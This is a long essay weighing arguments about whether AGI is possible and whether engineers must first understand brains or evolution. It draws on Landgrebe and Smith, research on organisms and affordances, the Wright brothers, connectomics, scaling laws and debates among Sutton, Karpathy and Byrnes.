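Even if brains are not computers, AGI could still be possible. To rule it out, Landgrebe and Smith also need an assumption that Rapaport identifies in their book, that human-level intelligence can only be engineered by emulating the human "neurocognitive system". Most AI researchers have a looser aim. In Rapaport's terms, a program simulates a behaviour if it gets the same results by any method, and emulates it if it also goes through the same steps. Human intelligence covers a range, and an AGI only has to fall within it.

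Rapaport also objects that Landgrebe and Smith have shown only a practical impossibility, using known mathematics, and not a logical one. This objection is weaker, because if nobody could ever obtain the necessary models, builders would fail just as surely as if the task were logically impossible. But Landgrebe and Smith haven't shown that people will always be limited to the mathematics they know now.

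Some opponents of Landgrebe and Smith argue from physics. The physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal quantum computer could simulate any finite physical system, which would include a brain. Landgrebe and Smith call this principle a conjecture, and add that nobody could measure the starting state of a brain's roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles. That is a strong objection to copying a brain particle by particle. They also object that a perfect simulation would reproduce only one of the many paths the system might have taken. But a human life is also a single path, and a simulated person who followed one would be as intelligent as the original.

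### What should machines be unable to do?

If no adequate model of human intelligence is obtainable, machines should fail at something people can do, perhaps conversation. Rapaport quotes Landgrebe and Smith's book as saying that "mastery of language" is both necessary and sufficient for AGI, and that there is no distribution from which to sample adequate training material. Yet language models trained on samples of text now hold long conversations on unplanned subjects. Landgrebe and Smith reply in *Intelligence. And what computers still can't do* that the models understand nothing and merely compute the most likely sequence of symbols. That claim is about how a model produces its answers and doesn't settle how good they can be.

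The 2026 paper makes a more specific forecast, that machines will be unable to cope with sequences of tokens missing from their training material. (Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model processes.) Taken literally, this is already false. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ possible sequences of 20 tokens, and a model trains on perhaps tens of trillions of tokens. Almost any freshly written paragraph therefore contains sequences that were not in the model's training material, and models routinely handle such paragraphs. Landgrebe and Smith presumably mean sequences of an unfamiliar kind. That forecast is useful because researchers can test it with new problems, and GPT-6 Astra's results on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 count against it.

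Landgrebe and Smith's criticism of older tests is better supported. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. Its staff had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Models from several companies could also reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. Leaked answers make scores too high, but some of the flaws lowered them because the tests rejected correct programs. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that faulty tests don't show that AGI is impossible.

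### How many uses does a screwdriver have?

In *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) argue that an organism continually makes and repairs itself, so some things are good or bad for it and it has goals of its own. It pursues those goals through affordances, which are the opportunities and obstacles in its surroundings.

Nobody can write a complete list of affordances. A screwdriver turns screws, but it can also open a can of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. An engine block can serve as a tractor's chassis, a paperweight or a surface for cracking coconuts. None of these uses follows logically from another, so studying engine blocks as paperweights won't alone reveal that they can be used to crack coconuts.

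The argument then goes:

1. General intelligence requires an ability to find and exploit new affordances.
2. Nobody can list all affordances in advance.
3. An algorithm can work only with the objects, properties and relations that its program or training has defined, and with whatever follows from them.
4. Therefore no algorithm can find a truly new affordance, and AI based on algorithms can't become AGI.

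Roli and colleagues compare an algorithm's world to Lego. The bricks can form a huge number of structures, but only ones that the way the bricks fit together allows. They think organisms are like a builder who also has sticky tape and a cutter. Such a builder can make parts of any shape, and nobody can say beforehand what the parts will be.

A fixed set of parts can describe things nobody foresaw. English has a fixed alphabet, so there are finitely many texts under a thousand characters, and they include a description of every use for a screwdriver that anyone will ever explain that briefly in English. A language model can in principle produce any of these texts, so its predefined parts don't exclude new uses, though it still has to pick out the good ones. The lack of a complete list of uses doesn't show that a program can't do this, any more than it shows that a person can't.

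Their test case is a robot that must open a coconut and has only an engine block. By moving at random, it may discover that the block is hard and sharp, but also that the block can tip over or slide to the left. Roli and colleagues conclude that the robot would need blind luck to know which discovery matters. That is fair for a robot that starts with no knowledge, but a chimpanzee starts with some, and a robot controlled by a language model would have a great deal of second-hand knowledge about nuts and hard corners. Roli and colleagues could answer that discoveries based on such knowledge aren't truly new. By that standard, though, a person who has cracked walnuts with a stone discovers nothing by trying a coconut on an engine block.

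Coconuts no longer make a good test, because the example has been published and a model may have been trained on it. A fair test would need unfamiliar objects and a goal that nobody has written about.

A machine can even gain a new affordance by accident, without any insight. In *Emergence of Organisms*, an earlier paper by Roli and Kauffman, a floor-sweeping robot hits an obstacle and gets a dent. The dent happens to fit some bumps in the floor near the charging sockets, so the robot reaches the sockets faster. If the robot had a program that kept whatever helped it recharge, it could go on using the dent.

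Roli and colleagues also claim that an AI system's outputs depend entirely on its inputs, so nothing it does originates in its internal history. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world* replies that a language model has gigabytes of internal history in its weights, and more in the text it is working from. The reply seems right, since two models can answer the same question differently if training gave them different weights.

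Roli and colleagues call it a "quite serious" objection to their view that an algorithm might imitate an organism so well that no experiment could tell the two apart. They answer that their theory explains more about living things, such as how organisms repair themselves. They also concede that machines may gain "quite impressive and general abilities". A machine that matched people on every test would be AGI by the usual definitions, even if it had no goals of its own.

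### Knowing which problem to solve

Jaeger's later work relies less on lists and more on an argument about goals. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023), he argues that living systems can set their own goals because they manufacture themselves. Jaeger and colleagues distinguish the "large world" of an organism, full of vague problems and ambiguous clues, from the "small world" of an algorithm, where every problem is already well defined. They think an organism, which must first work out what is relevant, can do so only because it is fragile and mortal and so has something to lose. The notes to Brain Inspired's *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026) call the ability to judge which problem is worth solving a fundamental difference between organisms and AI.

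A machine might solve every problem people gave it but never notice which problem mattered. This is a more plausible weakness than the one the coconut example suggests. Researchers can test for it by giving a machine a messy situation with no stated task and seeing what it attends to. If the machine did well, its immortality would be no reason to rate it lower. Machines can also acquire goals from rewards, much as animals acquired theirs through natural selection.

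Roli and colleagues also predict that software can never support open-ended evolution, in which truly new possibilities keep appearing. Their evidence is Avida, a simulation whose digital organisms evolve into predators and parasites but exploit only resources that the programmers built in. Newer simulations use language models. In *TerraLingua* (2026), agents without preset objectives invent their own conventions and texts. *OpenLife* (2026) reports agents that adapt to a hostile environment and reshape their surroundings. These results challenge the prediction but don't refute it, because the agents start with models trained on a vast amount of human writing, and researchers still disagree about what counts as open-ended.

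*A Matter of Time* (2026) sets a stricter standard. Living systems often gain new senses, ways of acting and codes, so they change which adaptations are possible as well as choosing among them. An agent that writes itself a new software tool partly meets this standard. It doesn't grow a new sense organ, but it would be hard to show that general intelligence requires one.

### Eyes on a tail

Biologists can believe that engineers can learn much from living things without believing that computers are incapable of intelligence. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (Pezzulo and Levin, 2026) uses a definition of intelligence attributed to the psychologist William James: a fixed goal with variable means. By this definition, cells, tissues and machines can all be intelligent.

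Experimenters have produced tadpoles with eyes on their tails. The optic nerves connect to the spinal cord instead of the brain, yet the tadpoles can learn visual tasks. Flatworms placed in a barium solution lose their heads, then grow new ones that tolerate barium after changing the activity of only a handful of genes. A cross-section of a newt's kidney tubule normally contains eight to ten cells. When experimenters make the cells larger, fewer of them form the same tube, and if the cells are large enough, just one bends around itself to make the tube. The tadpoles and flatworms, at least, solved their problems without a new round of mutation and selection.

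Pezzulo and Levin draw five design principles from such cases: autonomy at every scale, growth from active parts, constant rebuilding of abilities, use of the body's physical constraints, and system-wide signalling that lets goals direct the parts. They say life's flexibility and its capacity to keep taking on new kinds of problem remain "largely unparalleled" in current AI. Levin's laboratory receives research funding from a company that wants to work on biology-inspired AI, so he has a stake in this approach. But the gap is real for bodies, and *Cognition spaces* (2026) also finds artificial systems far from organisms, which replace their own parts while remaining the same individual.

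This suggests a test that current machines might well fail. An engineer could move a robot's camera from its head to its leg and see whether the robot could still find its way around without retraining. Failure would show that the robot lacked a kind of adaptability that tadpoles have. It wouldn't show that computation was the cause, and Pezzulo and Levin don't think it would. It also wouldn't rule out AGI as Hendrycks and colleagues define it, because their definition leaves out motor skills.

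## Must builders first understand how nature does it?

The biologists who study tadpoles with eyes on their tails recommend that engineers look to living things for ideas. The strong argument is that engineers must understand how nature produced intelligence before they can produce it themselves. The founders of AI expected something similar. *Cajal's legacy in the digital era* (2025) quotes their proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which rested on the conjecture that people could describe every part of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to imitate it.

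Symbolic AI, which dominated from the 1960s to the 1980s, came close to requiring builders to understand intelligence first because, as Zador explains, the programmer had to spell out the procedure the system would follow. Neural networks, which extract their procedures from data, then overtook it. So the approach that came to dominate did not require people to describe intelligence first. But Zador also points out that neural networks drew on neuroscience while symbolic AI drew on psychology, so the more successful approach was also the one closer to biology.

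The answer depends largely on whether builders are supposed to understand the brain, the method of building, or the finished machine. Engineers who train a language model know exactly how each training step changes the weights, because they wrote the rule. They know far less about why the finished weights give good answers, and they may know nothing about brains.

### Results without explanations

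In *A Perfect and Beautiful Machine* (2012), Daniel Dennett wrote that Charles Darwin and Alan Turing had both discovered what he called "competence without comprehension". Darwin realised that natural selection could produce complex organisms without any understanding of what it was doing. Before Turing, "computers" were people, who had to understand mathematics to do their jobs. Turing saw that a machine could do the same work without knowing what arithmetic is.

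A calculator's designer understands arithmetic even though the calculator doesn't, whereas evolution involved no understanding at all. Masley (2026), in *The unlearned lessons of evolution*, stresses that if evolution was unguided, a blind process with no particular goal built every part of human thought, one small step at a time. Understanding therefore can't be strictly necessary for producing intelligence, so a defender of the strong argument has to reply instead that human builders need it to save time.

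Animal breeding is a better test of that reply, because the breeders were people with ordinary lifespans. Marsh, Scarsbrook and colleagues identified a dog from Türkiye that lived about 15,800 years ago and one from Britain that lived about 14,300 years ago (*Dogs were widely distributed across western Eurasia during the Palaeolithic*, 2026). Dogs are the only domestic animal older than farming, according to *Genomic history of early dogs in Europe* (2026). Nobody knows how deliberately people changed the first dogs, so later livestock is a clearer case. Livestock breeders had poor theories. Until the mid-18th century, most people believed that climate and soil shaped an animal more than parentage did, according to *Imre Festetics and the Sheep Breeders' Society of Moravia*. *Themes of Biological Inheritance in Early Nineteenth Century Sheep Breeding* opens with a breeder's remark that forming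 a constant breed was "not yet a mathematically solvable problem".

Livestock breeders got results before the science of genetics existed. The English brothers Charles and Robert Colling produced the bull Comet in 1804, 18 years before Gregor Mendel was born. Comet's father was also his mother's father, and both his parents had the same mother. He sold for 1,000 guineas, about 35 years of a farm worker's wages, and became a founder of the Shorthorn breed. Siekmann, Mullin and colleagues (2026), in *Comet the bull, a historical genome from the agricultural revolution*, recovered his DNA from a tooth. They found that long stretches where the copies from his two parents matched made up 45.3% of the genome. That is close to the inbreeding coefficient of 47.1% that the geneticist Sewall Wright had calculated from Comet's pedigree. The coefficient is the chance that both copies of a gene descend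 from a single copy in a shared ancestor. Wright went on to use such pedigrees in working out how populations evolve, so the breeders' work contributed to the theory.

Theory has since helped breeders in turn. Siekmann and colleagues compare unimproved village cattle, which typically give less than 1,000 litres of milk per lactation, with elite cattle that give more than 10,000. Breeders made much of that gain after they had genetics and statistics to guide them. This is a good argument for the modest claim that knowledge helps.

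Breeding is a limited precedent for AGI, though. The Collings could adjust cattle without understanding them because nature had already supplied animals that grew, digested grass and reproduced. AI builders have to supply their own starting material, a network and a learning rule. Builders of language models do inherit text that intelligent people wrote, and they can train a model on it without knowing how the writers' brains produced it.

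### What the Wright brothers took from birds

Flight is the usual example of a natural ability that engineers reproduced by methods that differ from nature's. The history is more mixed, because the Wright brothers watched birds and also did a great deal of science.

Orville Wright recalled, in a piece reprinted with his *How We Made The First Flight*, that a book about birds aroused the brothers' interest in flight in 1899. If a bird could soar without muscular effort, they saw no reason why wings couldn't hold up a man. In a letter of May 1900, *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, Wilbur wrote that when a gust tipped a buzzard to one side, the bird seemed to level itself by twisting one wing tip up and the other down. He planned to control a glider in the same way.

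In his notes from later that year, *Observations on Soaring*, he wrote that buzzards, which hold their wings in a shallow V, had more trouble balancing in strong winds than eagles and hawks, which hold theirs level. Most earlier designers had used the V shape because a wing built that way rights itself in calm air. The Wrights gave it up and left the balancing to the pilot.

Orville later played this down, saying he could think of nothing original that the brothers had learned from birds. *The Critical Twist* (Callander, 1989) quotes him comparing birds to a magician, because you notice how the trick works only after you know it. By then the Wrights had spent years in court over who had invented wing-twisting, which may have biased his memory. Wilbur's letter predates the lawsuits and is better evidence. But Wilbur learned only the principle from birds. He found a way to build it when he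 absent-mindedly twisted the cardboard box from an inner tube while chatting with a customer in the bicycle shop.

For the wings themselves, the brothers relied on measurement. Their 1901 glider lifted far less than they had calculated. In *The Early History of the Airplane*, they blame the published tables of air pressure. Authorities disagreed by 50% about even the simplest quantity, the force of a wind striking a flat plate head-on. So the brothers built two testing machines and measured nearly 50 surfaces at 2½-degree steps from 0 to 45 degrees, which gave more than 900 results.

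The Wright brothers' measurements showed a square plate receiving more pressure at 30 degrees to the wind than at 45, which seemed absurd. To check this, they made a weathervane with two plates at 80 degrees to each other, so that each met the wind at 40 degrees when the vane pointed straight ahead. If their table was right, the vane could not stay there, because the slightest turn would put more pressure on the plate at the smaller angle and push the vane further round, until the plates stood at about 30 and 50 degrees. The vane moved as predicted.

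The Wright brothers could not learn from birds how to design a propeller. They expected to borrow a theory from marine engineers, but after a century of use the engineers had only rules of thumb, and nobody could clearly explain how a ship's screw worked. Shipbuilders had managed without a theory by trying one screw after another. The Wrights couldn't run that many trials, so they argued about the theory for months. Their first propellers, designed entirely by calculation, turned 66% of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than their rivals had achieved.

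They understood the engine much less well. Orville recalls being delighted with its 12 horsepower and learning later that an engine of that size should have produced more than twice as much. They also had not fully solved balance when they first flew in December 1903. In 1904 their new machine sometimes rolled over in a turn, whatever the pilot did.

The Wrights needed to understand how wings behave in moving air, which is the same for a bird and a machine. They succeeded without feathers, flapping, or muscles, and without knowing how a bird grows or how its ancestors came to fly. Their success is strong evidence against the idea that builders must first understand the natural version. It is weaker support for the idea that builders can do without understanding altogether, because the brothers understood their own machine better than anyone before them had understood theirs.

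AI development currently looks more like that of the ship's propeller. The regularities that relate a model's performance to its training computation are also rules of thumb. Engineers can use them to plan a larger model without knowing why they hold, as long as someone can pay for the trials.

### Can an aeroplane catch a fish?

Zador anticipates the comparison with flight and thinks it supports his argument. An aeroplane flies faster, higher and further than any bird, and carries much more, but it can't dive into the water to catch a fish or swoop silently on a mouse. He argues that so-called general intelligence "is not general at all" but a particular set of human abilities, which a machine could match closely enough only if it had a structure like a brain's.

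This is partly right. Each required task rules out some designs, so a long list of tasks rules out many. Someone who wanted one machine to soar, dive, perch on a twig and feed its young might well end up with something very like a bird, but the Wright brothers didn't have to build a machine that did all that. People who want AGI do want it to perform a long list of tasks, though the usual definitions don't include everything a human body can do.

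The argument is weakest at its last step, which infers a single solution from many requirements. A trawler catches fish without resembling a pelican. Machines caught up without imitating birds even on a narrow measure of birdlike flying. In a letter in the Shapell collection, Orville Wright remarks that a buzzard glides at no better an angle than an aeroplane. Each human ability has to be examined separately to settle whether it is more like perching on a twig or more like gliding.

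In 2019 Zador said networks could not approach a four-year-old in language, reasoning or common sense. Machines mastered language first, using a design that has little to do with brains. Zador also thought that matching a mouse was the sensible next goal. He saw no evidence that human brains use any fundamentally new principle, so the step from mouse to human might be fairly small. Machines have instead learned to write and prove theorems before they can reliably load a dishwasher. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Zador quotes, gave a reason to expect that order: he thought that abstract thought was a recent trick and "not all that intrinsically difficult", whereas perception and movement rested on a billion years of evolution. Zador's argument is still fairly strong for physical skill, where his examples of what machines cannot do have held up best.

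"Structured similarly to a brain" is also vague. A language model loosely resembles a brain in that it has many simple units with adjustable connections. If that is similar enough, builders have already met Zador's condition. If the wiring must also resemble the cortex's, someone has to show which features of that wiring matter.

His conclusion wouldn't make understanding a prerequisite anyway. Even if a machine has to end up like a brain, training might get it there without the builders intending it. Zador himself mentions several learning methods that, when engineers supply unlabelled images, produce responses reminiscent of those in an animal's visual system.

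### What AI borrowed, and in what condition

Zador is right that AI has borrowed ideas from neuroscience. His list starts with the artificial neuron, and its best-known later entry is the convolutional network, which transformed computer vision.

If every unit in a layer of 10,000 receives every pixel of a 100 by 100 image, the layer has 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million weights. A neuron in the visual cortex responds only to its own small region of the visual field. If each artificial unit likewise receives only a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, the number of weights falls to 10,000 × 25 = 250,000. Engineers then gave every unit the same 25 weights, because an edge looks the same wherever it appears, so the whole layer has only 25. The small patches are an idea from biology, but sharing the weights exactly is an engineering convenience, since the synapses of one neuron can't copy those of another across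 the cortex.

Temporal-difference learning, a method from reinforcement learning, has a more tangled history. The learner keeps a running prediction of future reward and corrects it by an error:

error = reward now + new prediction − old prediction

Suppose a tone always comes before a drop of juice worth 1. At first the learner predicts nothing, so the juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. After training, the tone raises the prediction from 0 to 1, which gives an error of 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. When the juice arrives, the error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, because the learner expected it. If the juice doesn't come, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

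Some dopamine neurons follow this pattern closely, as Asterisk notes. They fire at the tone, don't respond to the expected juice, and fall below their usual rate when it doesn't come. But Richard Sutton, inspired by animal psychology, published the method in 1988, and neuroscientists recognised the match with dopamine only in the 1990s. According to *Integrating Model Development Across Computational Neuroscience, Cognitive Science and Machine Learning* (2023), psychology and neuroscience laid the foundations for reinforcement learning, which then transformed the understanding of dopamine.

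The third example is experience replay. DeepMind's 2013 program for playing Atari games stored its past moves and learned from them again in mixed order. According to R&D World, this works because the program gets more use out of each game and no single run of play dominates what it learns. Adam Marblestone, in Asterisk, calls the program partly a digital echo of the hippocampus, which replays an animal's recent experience. Replay in animals gave DeepMind's researchers a good reason to take the technique seriously, but the computer scientist Long-Ji Lin had already described it in 1992, two years before the best-known report of replay in sleeping rats.

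Language models are built on the transformer, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 as a tool for translation. For each piece of text, it calculates how relevant every other piece is and combines the pieces according to that relevance. Marblestone says the transformer "owes little to the brain". It is trained with backpropagation, and Overmann notes that researchers still debate whether brains have any equivalent.

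Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues argued in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017) that a better understanding of brains would help AI. In *AI and Neuroscience*, a summary for DeepMind's website, they complained, fairly, that this contribution is "often overlooked". The computer scientist Zhi-Hua Zhou writes in *Inspired, but not mimicking* (2022) that neuroscience can suggest what to try, but engineers usually need mathematics to work out how to do it. He adds that turning a finding directly into an algorithm is difficult and rarely worth the effort.

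Each idea that engineers borrowed from biology fits in a sentence, and the biology was incomplete and in places wrong when they borrowed it. The artificial neuron, for example, leaves out nearly everything a real neuron does. Nobody had a wiring diagram of the visual cortex when Yann LeCun trained a convolutional network to read postcodes in 1989.

The next advance in AI may need much deeper biology than earlier ones did, if the ideas that were easy to borrow from biology have run out. *The coming decade of digital brain research* (2024) calls the brain the most promising "Rosetta Stone" for giving machines advanced abilities. It says existing systems generalise poorly beyond their training, and considers brain-like mechanisms essential for a more general AI. But the weaknesses of current systems can't establish that the next idea must come from biology. Machines also handled language poorly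 when the transformer was developed, and it came from outside neuroscience.

### What would AGI be waiting for?

Biologists' progress so far helps show what the strong claim implies. That progress is most measurable in connectomes, which are maps of neurons and their connections.

| Tissue | Year of map | Neurons | Synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole worm (*C. elegans*) | 1986 | 302 | about 7,000 |
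| Whole brain of a fruit fly | 2024 | 139,255 | about 50 million |
| One cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex | 2025 | about 200,000 cells, including non-neurons | about 520 million |
| Whole human brain | none | about 86 billion | at least 100 trillion |

Progress in simulating the worm has been slow. John White and colleagues published its wiring in 1986, and an open-science project called OpenWorm has been trying to simulate the whole animal since 2011. In 2024 Zhao and colleagues published a model that joined 136 of the worm's neurons to a simulated body, which zigzagged towards a target as real worms do. That was an achievement, but it reproduced only one behaviour with fewer than half the worm's neurons, 38 years after the wiring was published.

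A map of neural connections shows where signals can go, but not what they do when they arrive. Randi and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, stimulated single neurons in living worms and recorded which others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The responses differed from what the anatomy predicted, partly because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they have no synapse with.

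Work on the fruit fly has gone surprisingly well by comparison. Dorkenwald and colleagues (2024) mapped the brain of one adult female in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*. Shiu and colleagues (2024) then used the map to build a simulation. They gave every neuron the same simple electrical behaviour, set the strength of each connection by its number of synapses, and used each neuron's chemical type to decide whether it excited or inhibited its partners. By switching on the simulated neurons that taste sugar, they correctly identified neurons that a real fly needs to start feeding. So researchers can learn a lot about a short, reflex-like circuit from a map, even when they ignore most of the cell biology.

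Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) dealt differently with what the map leaves out. They built a network with the wiring of 64 cell types from the fly's visual system and trained it to detect motion, which filled in the unknown connection strengths. The network's activity agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. AI methods thus helped to explain the biology before biologists had finished their work.

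When Zador wrote his paper, researchers were mapping a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, and he hoped the map would give engineers an experimental basis for new networks. The MICrONS consortium published the map in 2025. It had also recorded the activity of about 75,000 of the neurons while the mouse watched videos, so researchers can compare what a cell does with what it connects to. The sample is about 1/500 of a mouse's brain. Even by the lowest estimate, a human brain has roughly 190,000 times as many synapses as the sample.

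In *Artificial intelligence meets brain theory (again)*, Arbib (2025) warns against mistaking such data for an explanation. An artificial network may fit a huge set of recordings without helping researchers understand how the brain works.

Genetics is further from explaining intelligence than research on the brain's wiring is. Savage and colleagues (2018) compared the genomes and test scores of 269,867 people and found 205 regions associated with intelligence. All the variants together predicted about 5% of the differences between people. Okbay and colleagues (2022) studied years of schooling, which is easier to record, in about three million people and found 3,952 variants. A typical variant was associated with about a week and a half of extra education. The combined genetic score predicted 12 to 16% of the differences in schooling, but some of that reflects the homes that parents with such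 variants provide.

Even a complete list of this kind would not show how genes produce general intelligence, because these studies explain only why some people score higher than others. A gene that every human shares can't show up in them, however much it contributes to general intelligence. Researchers have a few candidates for such genes, such as the gene that enlarges the cortex of marmoset fetuses, but they cannot explain how a whole genome makes a brain adaptable.

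If building AGI required all of this knowledge, biologists would first have to explain how 302 neurons run a worm, then do the same for a brain with hundreds of millions of times as many neurons, and then trace that brain's growth back to thousands of genetic variants and the pressures that selected them. Marblestone calls present knowledge of neuroscience "primitive" and thinks that testing just Byrnes's theory of rewards would take brain-mapping megaprojects and probably more than a few years after that.

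Few people who want brain-like AI propose waiting until we understand how nature does it. Overmann, who calls neuroscience "data-rich but theory-poor", borrows a distinction from the vision scientist David Marr between what a system computes, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry it out. Biologists know most about the parts. Overmann compares studying them to inspecting a chip's transistors to find out what program it is running. He would rather guess the procedure from a few accepted facts about neurons, build it, and check that it doesn't contradict the biology. He thinks this would cost less than reaching AGI by scaling.

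Someone who believes the biology must be understood first could ask for much less than a full explanation, perhaps only the one principle that makes animals adaptable. That demand is more reasonable, but so far nobody has shown which principle it is. Anyone who proposes a candidate precisely enough to be useful also gives engineers something to program, and they can test whether it works in a machine long before anyone has confirmed it in a brain.

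## Does training a model do the work of evolution, and at what cost?

Natural selection produced intelligent animals without anyone directing or understanding it. So someone could accept that AGI's builders don't need to understand biology and still argue that they must run some process that does what selection did. Many AI researchers think training already does this, at least in part. They disagree about which part of selection's work it does, and their answers lead to very different estimates of how much computation AGI would take.

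### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation eventually work best. In 1997 a computer beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching through enormous numbers of moves, which dismayed researchers who had tried to program a human understanding of the game. Research on Go followed the same pattern 20 years later. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained expert knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. Vision researchers used to write programs that detected edges and simple solids, but later replaced them with networks that learn which features to detect.

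Sutton describes the same sequence each time. Researchers program what they know and get better results for a while. Then progress levels off, and a method based on search or learning overtakes theirs because computation has become much cheaper.

Sutton's argument counts against programming a machine with what neuroscientists know about how animals think of space or objects. He considers the contents of minds endlessly complex and wants machines to discover them. His argument counts much less against borrowing a way of learning from animals. His own temporal-difference learning drew on animal psychology, and he says convolution, an idea from the visual cortex, is one of the few things modern vision systems still build in. His examples are all well-defined tasks with a clear measure of success, and he chose them knowing how they had turned out.

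The essay *where the bitter lesson ends* (geohot, 2024), by George Hotz, founder of the driver-assistance company comma.ai, leaves open where hand design should stop. Hotz argues that a self-driving program should contain nothing about traffic cones because human DNA doesn't. But evolution was also a search, so he asks why engineers should hand-code what is in human DNA when they could evolve a driving agent, or even life.

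### What the scaling laws predict

Scaling laws put numbers on part of Sutton's argument. The best known comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained more than 400 language models of different sizes for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They fitted this formula to the results:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, N is its number of weights, and D is the number of tokens in its training text. The 1.69 is an estimate of how unpredictable the text is even to a perfect predictor. The team then trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For a model of that size, the formula gives

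1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

Doubling the training text would reduce the last term by about 18%, and doubling it again would reduce what remained by the same percentage. Each improvement of the same size therefore requires more additional text than the one before.

OpenAI reported predicting some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation. But a scaling law of this kind predicts a model's loss, and nobody can use it to determine the point at which a model starts to cope with unfamiliar problems. Its constants also describe one family of designs, so a better learning method would change them.

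People often cite the bitter lesson as a reason to scale up language models. In *Richard Sutton* (September 2025), Sutton told Patel that he has mixed feelings about this. Language models use massive computation, he said, but they also build in a great deal of human knowledge, and the supply of human text is limited. He called them "in some ways" a classic case of the lesson, because adding human knowledge improves them and feels good. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of an approach that relies on human knowledge and loses.

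Sutton's main objection is that a language model learns what a person would say and, in ordinary use, gets no feedback on whether it was right, whereas an animal acts, sees what happens and adjusts. Patel replied that developers can train a language model further by reinforcement learning, as they have done with mathematics problems. Sutton accepted that a model has a real goal when it works on a proof, but he thinks the physical world is different because a learner has to discover the consequences of its actions. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports that Sutton now thinks language models account for roughly a quarter of intelligence and that he has cofounded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning.

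Sutton takes animals as his model. He told Patel that if we understood a squirrel, we would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. He also said that imitation is not a basic learning process in animals. Songbirds seem to be a counterexample, although even they have to practise the songs they remember. The larger difficulty is that a squirrel inherits the results of hundreds of millions of years of selection on its ancestors, and Sutton's learner would need a substitute for that.

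### What stands in for evolution?

Animal intelligence comes from two nested processes. Evolution changes the genome across generations (the outer loop), and each animal learns during its life (the inner loop). Zador uses the phrase "supervised evolution" to describe training a network as both loops at once.

In Patel's *Andrej Karpathy* (October 2025), Karpathy, a former researcher at OpenAI and Tesla, answers Sutton with the example of a zebra, which runs after its mother within minutes of birth. A zebra couldn't learn to do that so quickly by trial and error, so the ability comes from evolution. Engineers can't rerun that evolution, so they use pretraining instead, which Karpathy calls "crappy evolution". Pretraining gives a network enough knowledge and ability for reinforcement learning to work.

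He learned the need for this at OpenAI, from a failed project to train agents to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. An agent that presses keys at random almost never does anything worth rewarding, so the agents had nothing to learn from. Developers later built such agents on top of language models, which have already learned what a web page is for. In a post that MarketNews reprinted, he calls the lack of rewards to learn from the "cold start problem" and describes pretraining as one candidate solution.

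Karpathy doesn't think the result of training resembles an animal. He calls language models "ghosts" because they have no bodies and come from imitating what people have put on the internet. Patel raised a second difference, that evolution gives an animal a way to find knowledge, whereas pretraining seems to supply the knowledge itself. Karpathy replied that pretraining does both, since the network absorbs facts and also develops internal procedures for learning and solving problems. He suspects that the facts hinder the network and would like to remove many of them, leaving what he calls a "cognitive core".

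Some evidence suggests that networks do develop these internal procedures. If a user gives a suitably trained network the pairs (1, 3), (2, 5) and (3, 7), followed by the number 4, it answers 9 without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. Karpathy recalls a study in which a network's internal calculations resembled gradient descent, the method engineers use to adjust weights during training. If so, training can produce a learning method that nobody wrote into the network, which is roughly what evolution did for animals.

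Patel also compared how much a model stores per token during training and during use. The 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 16 bits per weight, that comes to about 0.07 bits per training token. While processing a text, the model holds about 320 kilobytes per token, some 35 million times as much. Karpathy compares the weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago, and the text in front of the model to working memory. As in an animal, the slow process (here, training) leaves a highly compressed result, while the fast one keeps details. But the model loses those details when the session ends, whereas an animal keeps some of what it learned that day.

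Byrnes rejects the comparison between training and evolution. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), he prefers to compare the genome to the computer code that engineers write, and training to learning within a lifetime. Evolution then has no counterpart in the machine, because the engineers have taken its place. One of his arguments for expecting AGI to come about this way rests on two points about learning algorithms:

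- People wrote every well-known learning algorithm. Automated searches have mostly adjusted a few settings.
- Automated search works best on programs that are cheap to run and too complicated to write by hand, such as one that recognises trucks. A learning algorithm is the reverse. It may take weeks to run once, and it rests on a few simple principles.

In-context learning is an awkward case for Byrnes, since a search through possible weights did find it. He grants that GPT-3 "sorta" learns in this way but doubts that this is enough for AGI, because the model can't build one lasting discovery on another, which people do even within a single conversation. His disagreement with Karpathy therefore depends largely on whether a general intelligence must keep changing its weights as it works.

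Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, objects for a different reason. His *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023) argues against a forecast that AI abilities would suddenly take off as human abilities did. He says human abilities took off because humans began passing on what they had learned by teaching their children. Before that, each generation of animals performed billions of steps of learning, but nearly all of it was lost when they died, and only a slight change in their genes carried over.

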